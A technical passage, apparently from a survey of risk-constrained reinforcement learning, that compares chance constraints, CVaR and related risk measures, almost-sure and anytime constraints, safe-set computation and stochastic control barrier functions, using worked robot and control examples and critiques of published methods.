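The third row assumes that the robot follows the policy to which the limit applies. Many controllers plan ten steps ahead, take the first action and then make a new plan. Each new plan may have the full 1% risk of failure in its first step, which brings the largest possible failure probability back to 63%. Wang and Gros knew of no controller of this type that rigorously guaranteed a limit on the failure probability over the whole mission.

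Wang and Gros also explain why a limit fixed at the start is difficult for dynamic programming. Suppose the robot reaches one of two states with equal probability, then survives with probability 100% in one and 98% in the other. The average is 99%, which meets a 1% limit on failure. But dynamic programming chooses the action in each state separately, and checking the limit in each state would reject the second state. Such a check amounts to a renewed limit. A fixed penalty for failure avoids this problem because the average of the penalties in the two states equals the penalty on the average failure probability.

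To enforce the original limit exactly, Wang and Gros add a function F to the state. For each possible state, F gives the probability that the robot has stayed safe so far and is now in that state. The algorithm can use F to calculate how much risk the policy has already taken across all its possible runs. Adding F makes the problem much larger, because F is a function instead of a few numbers. How F changes also depends on the action the policy would take in every state, but their recursion includes only one action per step. Any practical version would have to choose a rule for each step that gives an action for every state. Wang and Gros illustrate the procedure on a two-step problem and leave a practical implementation to later work.

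Randomized policies raise the same issue. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) studies a Mars landing with a 0.1% risk limit and finds that choosing at random between policies reduces the expected cost. In the earlier Mars table, a planner could use the first policy with probability 8.6% and the second otherwise. The average risk would be 0.1%, and the expected drive would be about 60 cm shorter than with the second policy alone. But whenever the planner draws the first policy, the risk is 0.99%, about ten times the limit. The 2016 paper acknowledges that the chosen action may violate the chance constraint for someone who already knows the result of the random choice.

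### Failures of different severity

A chance constraint does not limit how bad the permitted failures are, as policy 3 showed. Dividing the limit between steps or renewing it at every state does not change this.

Risk allocation can make the outcome worse without changing the total risk limit. Suppose the robot from the earlier example passes a plastic cone at step 1 and a person at step 2. Changing from the equal split to the 0.1%/0.9% split lets it pass 2.1 cm closer to the person and raises the permitted risk of hitting them from 0.5% to 0.9%. The joint limit is still 1%, so the algorithm would count the change as an improvement if it shortened the route.

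Engineers can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of failure. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) gives each constraint on a spacecraft its own risk bound, with 0.1% as an example. The robot could have a limit of 1% for hitting cones and 0.001% for hitting people. Severity still has no effect within each category. A collision with a person at 2 meters per second has 400 times the kinetic energy of one at 0.1 meters per second, but both count equally toward the limit. If driving faster earns more reward, the agent has no reason to slow down in runs where it will hit someone anyway.

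## CVaR and other risk measures

The value at risk (VaR) constraint VaRα(C) ≤ d is equivalent to the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ α, so both limit the fraction of runs that go over budget, but not by how much. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs, so it also depends on how bad those runs are.

The meaning of α varies between papers. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses it for the confidence level, so α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of runs. If α were the tail size, 0.95 would mean an average over the worst 95% of runs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) averages the worst α of outcomes in one equation and the worst 1 − α two equations later.

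Confusing the tail size with the confidence level can change a result. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses ε for the tail size, but one of its proofs treats ε as the confidence level. For costs with an exponential tail, the paper's theorem limits the probability of going over budget to (1 − ε)/e, which is 29% at ε = 0.2. If ε is the tail size, the limit should be ε/e, or 7%. The two limits are equal at ε = 0.5, the value used in the paper's main experiments.

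### Calculating CVaR as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that

CVaRα(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, C − z)] / α }.

Suppose that of ten equally likely runs, seven have a cost of 0 and the other three have costs of 10, 20 and 60. At α = 0.2, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst two runs, (20 + 60)/2 = 40, which matches the result from the formula.

| z | Expected excess over z | z + excess / 0.2 |
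|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 |
| 20 | 4 | 40 |
| 30 | 3 | 45 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 |

Raising z by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(C > z)/α times as much from the second. This lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of runs cost more than z. The minimum is therefore at the VaR, which is 10 here. (Any z from 10 to 20 gives the same minimum.)

The formula replaces an average over an unknown tail with an ordinary expectation for each z. For every z, the expression is an upper bound on the CVaR, so the constraint holds if the expression is at most d for at least one z.

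### Coherence

A risk measure is coherent if it has four properties:

- If one policy never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed cost to every run adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of a sum of costs is at most the sum of their risks.

The first three follow directly from the formula for CVaR. For the last, let X and Y be two costs, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values that minimize the formula for each. The excess of X + Y over z₁ + z₂ is never more than the excess of X over z₁ plus the excess of Y over z₂. Using z₁ + z₂ in the formula for X + Y therefore gives at most CVaR(X) + CVaR(Y). CVaR(X + Y) is the minimum of that formula, so it is no larger.

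VaR lacks this last property. Suppose a robot's arm and its wheels each cause a cost of 100 in 6% of runs, independently. At α = 0.1, each has a VaR of 0, because each causes a cost in fewer than 10% of runs. At least one causes a cost in 11.6% of runs, so the VaR of the total is 100. Checking the VaR of each part separately would therefore miss this combined risk. The CVaR of each part is 60, and the CVaR of the total is 103.6, which is below the sum of 120.

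Some methods limit the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. McCarthy and colleagues point out that this measure is not coherent either. A policy that costs 100 in 90% of runs and nothing otherwise has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, for a total of 120. A policy that always costs 100 has a total of 100, although it never costs less than the first policy.

### What a CVaR limit implies

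CVaRα(C) ≤ d implies that at most a fraction α of runs exceed d. If a larger fraction did, the worst fraction α of runs would all exceed d, and so would their average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that, for this reason, people in finance often favor CVaR as a tractable, conservative substitute for VaR. The converse is false, because policy 3 exceeds 25 in only 0.1% of runs but has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1.

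CVaR is also never below the mean, so a CVaR limit of d implies an expected-cost limit of d. For nonnegative costs there is a bound in the other direction. The worst fraction α of runs contributes α × CVaR to the mean, and the other runs cannot reduce it, so

CVaRα(C) ≤ E[C] / α.

A mean cost of 2.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1. Keswani and colleagues prove this inequality and show that it holds with equality when a fraction α of runs all have the same cost and the rest have zero cost. Cutting the mean budget to 2.5 is a simple way to enforce the CVaR limit, but it excludes policy 1, whose mean cost and CVaR are both 10.

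A CVaR limit still allows rare disasters. For nonnegative costs and any k above d, it implies P(C ≥ k) ≤ αd/k. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, at most 0.025% of runs can cost 10,000 or more, which is a tenth of the bound Markov's inequality gives for a mean cost of 25. A policy that costs 10,000 in one run out of 4,000 and nothing otherwise still meets the CVaR limit exactly.

The best policy under a CVaR limit can still be randomized. With an expected-cost budget of 10, the earlier robot that made one choice per run could choose, with probability 0.1, a risky action that costs 100. If the same budget applies to CVaR at α = 0.1, the robot can still choose that action with probability 0.01.

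As the first section showed, CVaR separates policy 3 from policy 2 only when α is below 0.1. The next table uses α levels from researchers' experiments.

| Tail size α | CVaR of policy 2 (cost of 100 in 10% of runs) | CVaR of policy 3 (cost of 10,000 in 0.1% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 200 |

With a budget of 25, both policies pass at α = 0.5. If the share of runs with any cost is smaller than α, the CVaR is the mean divided by α. It then contains no more information about the tail than the mean does, and the constraint is equivalent to an expected-cost limit of αd. To distinguish policy 3 fully from an ordinary costly policy, an engineer needs an α close to the probability of the disaster, and that probability may be unknown.

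### Training with a threshold

The minimization formula leads to a training method. The constraint holds exactly when some z satisfies

E[max(0, C − z)] ≤ α(d − z).

For a fixed z, this is a limit on an expectation, so the Lagrangian method applies. After each batch of runs, the algorithm also raises the threshold z if more than a fraction α of runs have a total cost above z, and lowers it if fewer do. The excess depends on the total cost of the run, so the agent has to keep track of the cost so far, which researchers usually add to the state.

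The agent also needs to know how CVaR changes with the policy's parameters. If z is the VaR, the gradient is

∇CVaRα(C) = (1/α) E[max(0, C − z) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The gradient of CVaR has the same form as the gradient of the probability of a safe run, except that only runs that cost more than z contribute. With α = 0.01 and 100 runs per batch, about one run provides all the information about the tail. Hou and colleagues note that the noise in such gradients can grow in proportion to 1/α, so the estimates are least reliable for the rarest events.

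*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis et al., 2025) avoids the running total by limiting the risk of single steps. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that replace max(0, C − z)/α with other functions of C − z. The paper applies them to the cost of a step drawn at random according to how often the policy visits each state and action. For a fixed z, standard algorithms can solve the problem because it becomes an ordinary expected-cost problem with a modified cost per step.

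They prove that the Lagrangian version has the same optimal value as the constrained problem if, for every z in a range around the best one, some policy meets the limits with a margin. With neural networks, the two values differ only slightly if the network can approximate any policy closely. They also report fewer violations of the risk constraints on standard benchmarks.

This constraint differs from one on the CVaR of a run's total cost. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps. One robot has a cost of 1 at every step in 10% of runs, and another has a cost of 1 at ten steps in every run. For both, 10% of steps have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the CVaR per step at α = 0.1 is 1. The CVaR of the total cost is 100 for the first robot and 10 for the second.

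### Predicting the distribution of costs

An agent can also learn a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost from each state and action. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) calculates CVaR directly from this distribution, without long runs to estimate the tail. Its policy takes α as an input, so users can change the level of caution after training.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a distributional critic to enforce a CVaR limit. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and favors some randomness in the policy. As *GIN* (2022) describes, WCSAC's critic predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each state and action, and treats the future cost as Gaussian. The CVaR is then

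μ + σφ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse cumulative distribution function. WCSAC subtracts λ times this value from the predicted reward. The "worst case" in its name therefore means the average of a tail.

A Gaussian is a poor model of rare disasters. The next table assumes that the critic knows the exact mean and variance.

| | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
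|---|---|---|
| Policy 2 at α = 0.1 | 100 | 63 |
| Policy 3 at α = 0.1 | 100 | 565 |
| Policy 3 at α = 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,074 |

The estimate is too high for policy 3 at α = 0.1 and far too low at α = 0.001. A later version of WCSAC predicts quantiles instead, which can represent any shape of distribution, but the number of quantiles still matters. If a critic predicts 32 quantiles at the midpoints of equal probability intervals, the highest is at about the 98.4th percentile. Policy 3 has zero cost at that percentile, so the critic would estimate its CVaR as zero even if every predicted quantile were exact.

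The choice of α can also defeat the purpose of using CVaR. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compares its own algorithm with WCSAC at α = 0.9, because that setting gave WCSAC its best reward and cost. The paper calls this setting almost risk-neutral, and for most policies CVaR at that level differs only slightly from the mean.

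Tetteh and Fleming also point out that these critic networks estimate the tail of discounted future cost from a given state and action, whereas a safety limit usually applies to the total cost of a run. In their 2026 tests, WCSAC brought the worst tenth of runs within budget on two of four locomotion tasks.

### Exploring under a CVaR limit

Cautious agents may never discover the best safe behavior. McCarthy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze that has a cost limit of 5. A short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while a longer path always costs 4. If the chance of a guard is 15%, the short path has an expected cost of 4.7, so an expected-cost limit allows it. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so a CVaR limit requires the longer path.

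Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), extends WCSAC. It trains several critics and measures uncertainty by how much their estimates differ. While collecting data, the agent favors actions that have a high reward and a low tail cost under the more optimistic estimates. The policy meant for deployment still learns from the usual WCSAC objective. The next table gives the share of ten training runs in which each method learned to take the long path.

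| Chance of a guard | SAC with an expected-cost limit | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC could get stuck taking neither path, and they suspect it overestimated the cost of the long path. ORAC's advantage shrank in more complex tasks. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, McCarthy and colleagues measured each method's CVaR at the level used to train it.

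| Method | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: CVaR | PointButton1: reward | PointButton1: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

Every difference between ORAC and WCSAC at the same α is smaller than the spread the paper reports. SAC with an expected-cost limit had much higher tail costs, but its mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7 exceeded that limit. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a policy that met the expected-cost limit would have performed.

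A third test used a building's energy system and set a limit of 720 on the cost of deviating from the desired temperature. At α = 0.05, WCSAC and ORAC reduced the CVaR from 861 to about 700, but they more than doubled the penalty for electricity demand. During power outages, the rare event in this task, the share of time steps outside the comfortable range fell only from 73% to 70% with WCSAC and 65% with ORAC. The total cost also includes ordinary hours, so an agent can lower its CVaR without handling outages much better. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC, like WCSAC, does not guarantee safety during training.

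### Basing the penalty on recent runs

Keswani and colleagues object to WCSAC adjusting λ using its critic's estimate of risk, because the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, still uses a quantile critic to choose actions, but it updates λ using the actual costs of recent runs. This is the Lagrangian method's update with the CVaR of those costs instead of their mean. The CVaR of a batch is never below its mean, so λ rises at least as fast as it would under an expected-cost limit. SL-SAC also adds random noise when training its reward critics, which helps them avoid poor solutions.

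Errors in the critic can still mislead the policy. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root mean square error of the predicted quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε. (Their δ is unrelated to the risk limit in a chance constraint.) The bound is 1.4δ for the worst half of runs but 32δ for the worst thousandth. An engineer could subtract this margin from the budget, but δ is unknown because it depends on the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues leave out the margin and argue that the error is small because the critic's training loss becomes small. A small loss is weak evidence of this because the loss compares the critic's predictions with targets that come partly from its own predictions for later states.

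In the reported experiments, SL-SAC was trained at ε = 0.5 with a budget of 25 and had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. With the simulated four-legged Ant, for example, it had a reward of 3,104 and a mean cost of 3.6, compared with 2,846 and 10.6 for WCSAC. In a driving simulator, no method met the much tighter limit of 0.1 on mean cost.

The main results table gives mean costs, not CVaR, but CVaR is at most E[C]/α, so the means allow a partial check. If the reported means are accurate, a mean of at most 12.5 guarantees that CVaR for the worst half of runs is within the budget of 25. SL-SAC achieved this in seven of the ten tasks. For the worst tenth of runs, the same guarantee requires a mean of at most 2.5, which SL-SAC achieved in three tasks. In the other seven, CVaR for the worst tenth may or may not have been within budget.

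Hou and colleagues avoid estimating the tail during training. Their method trains five cost critics and penalizes actions on which they disagree. They derive the penalty from a formula for the tail of a Gaussian, but it reduces to the spread of the critics' predictions times a constant, which is about 0.002 with the default settings. Each critic predicts a mean, so the spread reflects uncertainty about the mean, not the frequency of costly runs. The penalty has no effect when λ is zero, and Hou and colleagues state that it provides no safety guarantee. In 175 training runs across five tasks, no competing method had both a higher mean reward and a lower mean CVaR on any task.

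### When the best plan changes midway

A plan that minimizes CVaR at the start of a run may no longer look best later. Suppose an obstacle blocks a robot's path in 10% of runs, and the other runs cost nothing. At the obstacle, the robot can take a detour, which costs 50, or squeeze past, which costs 100 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise.

| When the robot calculates CVaR at α = 0.1 | Detour | Squeeze past |
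|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 50 | 40 |
| At the obstacle | 50 | 100 |

Before the run, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those with an obstacle, so CVaR is the average cost over all of those runs, and squeezing past has the lower CVaR. Once the robot has reached the obstacle, the worst tenth of outcomes from squeezing past all have a cost of 100, so the detour is better. This change of preference is called time inconsistency.

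With a CVaR limit of 45, the plan to squeeze past is acceptable when measured from the start, but neither option is acceptable when measured from the obstacle. A robot that recalculates at the obstacle will take the detour. This raises its CVaR measured from the start to 50, so the more cautious choice breaks the original limit.

Expected cost does not have this problem, because the mean for the whole run equals the average of the means calculated later in the run. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) notes that this "tower property" fails for most static risk measures, those applied once to the total cost.

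Nested risk measures restore consistency by applying CVaR at every step. The agent works backward from the end of the run, choosing the action that minimizes the CVaR of the next cost plus the value of the next state. In the example, it would plan from the start to take the detour.

However, nested CVaR is difficult to interpret and can be extremely conservative. The robot from an earlier section that made ten decisions per run, each with an independent 10% chance of a cost of 10, had a static CVaR of 28.5 at α = 0.1. Its nested CVaR at the same level is 100, because each decision adds the average cost of its worst 10% of outcomes, which is 10. The probability that a run has a total cost of 100 is only one in ten billion. The robot would therefore violate a limit of 30 on nested CVaR, even though it meets the same limit on static CVaR.

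### A correction to dynamic programming for CVaR

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a way to optimize static CVaR by adding the current tail size to the state. In the obstacle example, the tail size changes from 10% at the start to 100% at the obstacle, so a robot with this information would keep its original plan. Several later algorithms used the method, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues proved that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely it divides the possible tail sizes.

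Their counterexample uses rewards, which we can convert to costs by subtracting each from 100. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always costs 90. In state 1, the agent can choose a safe action that costs 100, or a gamble that costs 150 with probability 40% and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.5, the safe policy has a CVaR of 100. With the gamble, the worst half of runs consists of 20% of all runs at 150 and 30% at 90, which gives a CVaR of 114. The best possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the 2015 method gives 96.

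The method compares different mixtures of runs from the two states that could make up the tail. For a fixed policy, the true CVaR is the highest value over these mixtures.

| Share of the tail from state 1 | Safe action | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 60% | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The true CVaRs are 100 and 114, the highest values in the first two columns of costs. The 2015 method first picks the better action for each mixture and then takes the highest resulting cost, which is 96. But the agent has to choose one action before knowing which mixture is worst for it, so no policy achieves 96. With a budget of 98, an engineer using this method would wrongly conclude that some policy meets it.

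The error arises only when the method searches for the best policy. Hau and colleagues confirm that the method correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy, and they prove that a similar method works for optimizing VaR. Methods that add the running total of cost to the state, like the threshold method above, do not have this error.

### Entropic and spectral measures

The entropic risk measure gives exponentially more weight to high costs:

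(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)], with θ > 0.

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, an agent can calculate entropic risk backward one step at a time without tracking past costs, as long as costs are not discounted. At θ = 0.001, the entropic risk is 10.5 for policy 2 and about 3,140 for policy 3. However, θ is hard to choose because it does not correspond to any fraction of runs. The measure is also not coherent, because doubling every cost does not generally double the risk.

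Entropic value at risk (EVaR) uses a tail size instead:

EVaRα(C) = min over θ > 0 of (1/θ) log(E[exp(θC)] / α).

EVaR is coherent and never lower than CVaR at the same α. At α = 0.1, policies 2 and 3 both have a CVaR of 100, but their EVaRs are 100 and about 4,320. EVaR can therefore reflect a disaster much rarer than α, if the agent knows the disaster's probability and cost. Hau and colleagues found that a published method for calculating EVaR step by step was wrong even for a fixed policy. They corrected the calculation, but showed that optimizing EVaR step by step still fails.

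Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of the cost quantiles in which higher costs never get less weight than lower ones. CVaR is the special case that weights the worst fraction α equally and gives the rest no weight. An engineer could instead add half the mean to half the CVaR at α = 0.001, which gives 10 for policy 1, 55 for policy 2 and 5,005 for policy 3.

As α approaches zero, both CVaR and EVaR approach the maximum cost, ignoring outcomes of probability zero. A limit on that maximum is an almost-sure constraint.

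## Almost-sure constraints and random disturbances

An almost-sure limit requires violations to have probability zero. Engineers can enforce it by tracking the remaining budget or by ruling out every action that could lead to failure. The disturbances determine whether any policy can meet the limit, and some common models of random noise make it impossible.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

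A policy that depends only on the agent's current position can't account for the damage already done. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses left or right. Going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With a damage budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy without memory has to go right immediately, because any positive probability of going left means it could go left six times in a row.

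If the limit of 5 applies only to expected damage, the best policy needs no memory. It goes left with probability 5/6 each time, so damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of runs.

Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, gives the agent the missing information by adding the remaining budget z to its state. The budget starts at z₀ = d, and after each step

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

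Without discounting, this is the rule for the remaining budget ηₜ from the first section. Dividing by γ accounts for the smaller weight of later costs. For example, if d = 10, γ = 0.9 and the first step costs 1, the agent has 9 left. The next step's cost is weighted by 0.9, so a cost of 10 there would use up the remaining budget.

The method then changes the objective, which is to minimize a task cost such as the time taken. Each step incurs the usual task cost while z is at least zero and an infinite cost once z is negative. A policy with a finite expected cost must therefore have zero probability of overspending. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for the new objective has a finite cost, it is also optimal for the almost-sure problem.

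Training with infinite costs is impractical, so the implemented version uses a finite penalty n for each step after the budget runs out. The agent then weights the penalty for overspending by its probability. Suppose n = 200 and a shortcut saves 1 unit of task cost, but with probability p it puts the agent over budget with ten steps left. The expected penalty is about 2,000p, so the agent takes the shortcut whenever p is below 0.05%. Raising n to 100,000 lowers this threshold to 0.0001%, but no finite n lowers it to zero.

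Very large penalties also make training less reliable. In a test by Sootla and colleagues, raising the penalty n to 10,000 or more produced more outliers in the safety costs, which they attribute to numerical problems. They prove that the best achievable value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but caution that in some settings the policy for a large n may still be a poor approximation. The method doesn't address violations during training.

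Like a chance constraint, the penalty does not depend on the size of the violation. Once z is negative, the penalty is n at every remaining step, regardless of the agent's actions.

### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, forbid overspending instead of penalizing it. Their anytime constraint requires

P(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ d at every step t) = 1.

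If costs are never negative, the running total can't fall, so the anytime constraint is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total for the run. The two can differ when some costs are negative, as when a car refuels. Suppose a car with a 50-liter tank needs 60 liters to reach a filling station, takes on 40 liters there and uses 20 more. Its total is 40 liters, which is within the 50-liter budget, but the anytime constraint rules out this route because the car would run dry before the station.

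The algorithm adds the cumulative cost to the state. It then lists every combination of state and cumulative cost that the agent could reach from the start, and allows an action only if every cost the action might incur keeps the total within d. This check covers only the next step, so the agent could still reach a point where no action is allowed. The planner assigns these dead ends a value of minus infinity and so avoids them. The resulting problem has no separate constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

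Randomization has no advantage under an almost-sure constraint, unlike under an expected-cost limit. If a policy chooses at random between two actions, each must be safe by itself, so the agent can take the one with the higher expected reward.

The main difficulty is that the number of possible total costs can double with every step. In one test with 15 steps, the exact method took about a minute. McMahan and Zhu therefore also give an approximate method, which rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit ℓ. Over H steps, the true total may exceed the budget by up to Hℓ. With a tolerance of 10% of the budget, this method solved problems with 100 steps in about 2 seconds. An engineer can restore the guarantee by reducing the budget by Hℓ, but the policy may then earn much less reward.

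Under an almost-sure constraint, small changes in cost can also have large effects. With a budget of 10, the agent may take a shortcut that always costs 10, but not one that always costs 10.01. Under an expected-cost limit of 10, the agent could still take the second shortcut in 99.9% of runs, provided the alternative costs nothing.

### Computing a safe set

If the budget is zero, the agent must never make an unsafe transition. The remaining budget is then always zero, so the agent needs only a list of safe actions for each state. Suppose a warehouse robot has the following choices, and the only unsafe event is a fall.

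| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock |
| Dock | Leave | Corridor |
| Corridor | Return | Dock |
| Corridor | Take the ramp | Ramp |
| Ramp | Climb | Corridor (95%), ledge (5%) |
| Ramp | Brake | Ramp (90%), ledge (10%) |
| Ledge | Step back | Corridor (99.9%), fall (0.1%) |
| Ledge | Stay | Ledge (99%), fall (1%) |

To find the safe actions, an engineer removes every action that might lead to a fall or to a state with no actions left, and repeats this until nothing changes.

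1. Both actions on the ledge can lead to a fall, so the engineer removes them. The ledge now has no actions left.
2. Both actions on the ramp can lead to the ledge, so the engineer removes them too.
3. Taking the ramp from the corridor leads to a state with no actions, so it goes as well.
4. The remaining actions are waiting, leaving the dock and returning to it. None of them can lead out of the dock and the corridor, so these two states form the safe set.

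The robot can now move between the dock and the corridor forever without falling. The procedure never used the percentages, because in a finite model an almost-sure constraint depends only on which transitions are possible. The safe set would be the same if the chance of falling while stepping back were 90% or one in a billion. If it were exactly zero, the robot could always step back from the ledge safely, and the ramp and the ledge would both be in the safe set.

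This makes the constraint very strict. If the robot takes the ramp once, climbs and then steps back from the ledge if necessary, its chance of falling is 5% × 0.1%, or one in 20,000. The almost-sure constraint rules out this plan, just as it rules out jumping off the ledge.

Castellano and colleagues extend the calculation to larger budgets, with damage measured in whole units. Let k(s, a) be the smallest budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and be certain never to overspend, provided it acts well afterward. It satisfies

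k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage from s to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

The maximum covers every next state with positive probability, however small, and the minimum is over next actions because the agent chooses them. The algorithm starts with k = 0 everywhere and applies the formula until the values stop changing. The agent may then take any action whose k is at most its remaining budget. Suppose a fall causes one unit of damage, after which staff return the robot to the dock. Taking the ramp then has k = 1. With a budget of 1, the robot may use the ramp until its first fall and must then stay off it.

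An expected-cost limit is as strict as an almost-sure constraint when costs are never negative and the budget is zero, because E[C] ≤ 0 then holds only if C is zero with probability one. The Lagrangian method is awkward with this budget, though. The average cost is never below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall.

### Learning which actions can lead to failure

The safe-set calculation requires a list of the possible transitions. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, propose learning the unsafe actions from experience instead. Besides its reward, the agent receives a damage signal D after each step, which is 1 if the transition was unsafe and 0 otherwise. It keeps a barrier value B(s, a) for each state and action, starting at zero, and updates it by

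B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

When D = 1, the logarithm is minus infinity, which permanently marks the action as unsafe. If every action in the next state is already marked, the maximum is minus infinity, so the action that led there is marked too. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action, can run at the same time and avoid the marked actions.

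The learned values match the safe-set calculation only after the agent has observed the relevant failures. In the warehouse, stepping back from the ledge keeps a value of zero, which marks it as safe, until the robot falls while stepping back, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. The method therefore reduces repeated violations during training but can't prevent the first ones.

The 2021 paper calculates how much data is enough if the agent can sample any action in any state, for example in a simulator. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least μ. With S states and A actions, the agent finds all the possible transitions with probability at least 1 − β if it samples each action in each state at least

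(1/μ) ln(2S²A/β)

times. For the warehouse, with five states including the fall, two actions, μ = 0.001 and β = 1%, this is about 9,200 samples per action. If the rarest fall had a probability of one in a billion, the number would be about 9.2 billion. The exact probability of a fall has no effect on the safe set, but it has a large effect on how long the agent takes to discover that a fall is possible.

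### Bounded and unbounded disturbances

The warehouse has only a few possible outcomes for each action. Physical systems usually have a continuous range of disturbances, and almost-sure safety then depends on whether that range is limited. Suppose a robot's sideways position changes by

x′ = x + u + w,

where u is the controller's correction and w is a random disturbance. The robot must keep x between −1 and 1.

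If w always lies between −0.2 and 0.2, a controller that can correct by 0.2 per step is strong enough. At x = 1, it sets u = −0.2, so even the largest disturbance brings the robot back only to the edge. If the controller can correct by only 0.1, the removal procedure from the warehouse example shrinks the safe range by 0.1 at each end in every round. After nine rounds, only positions between −0.1 and 0.1 remain, and the tenth round removes those too. From any starting point, ten consecutive large disturbances in the same direction could push the robot out.

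Now suppose w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, and u can take any value. The best correction is u = −x, which aims for the center of the range. The robot then leaves the range only if w is more than five standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about 5.7 in ten million per step. The probability of at least one failure grows with the number of steps.

| Number of steps | Probability of leaving the range |
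|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000057% |
| 1,000 | 0.057% |
| 1 million | 44% |
| 10 million | 99.7% |

At ten steps per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. No controller can do better, because aiming for the center of the range gives the best chance of landing in it under a Gaussian disturbance, and a controller can do this from every position. The removal procedure would delete every action in its first round. An almost-sure constraint then has no solution, and it provides no basis for preferring this controller to one that fails in half its steps.

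*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that if the disturbances are unbounded, the system will eventually leave the safe set with probability one. This is true for a bounded safe range with noise like that in the example, but not in general. If the only requirement were x ≥ −1, the controller could keep the total probability of failure small forever, though not zero, by aiming farther from the edge at every step. A system whose noise disappears near the boundary could even stay safe with probability one.

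### Continuous time and Clark's theorem

In the example, a single large disturbance can carry the robot from the center to outside the range in one step. Many control engineers model noise in continuous time as Brownian motion, which moves randomly but never jumps. The robot then has to pass through every position on its way to the edge, so a controller that reacts continuously might always be able to turn it back. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) set out to show how a controller could keep the system safe this way with probability one.

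A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its boundary and negative outside. Without noise, a controller can keep the system safe by ensuring that dh/dt ≥ −h. The value of h may then decrease, but no faster than h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero. Clark applied the same idea to systems of the form

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW.

Here f describes how the system moves by itself, g the effect of the control u, and σ the strength of the Brownian noise W. For a one-dimensional system, Clark's condition is

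h′(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + ½σ(x)²h″(x) ≥ −h(x).

The left side is the average rate at which h changes. The function h is a zero control barrier function if the controller can always meet this condition inside the safe set. Clark's Theorem 3 states that if the controller always meets the condition there, the system stays safe forever with probability one.

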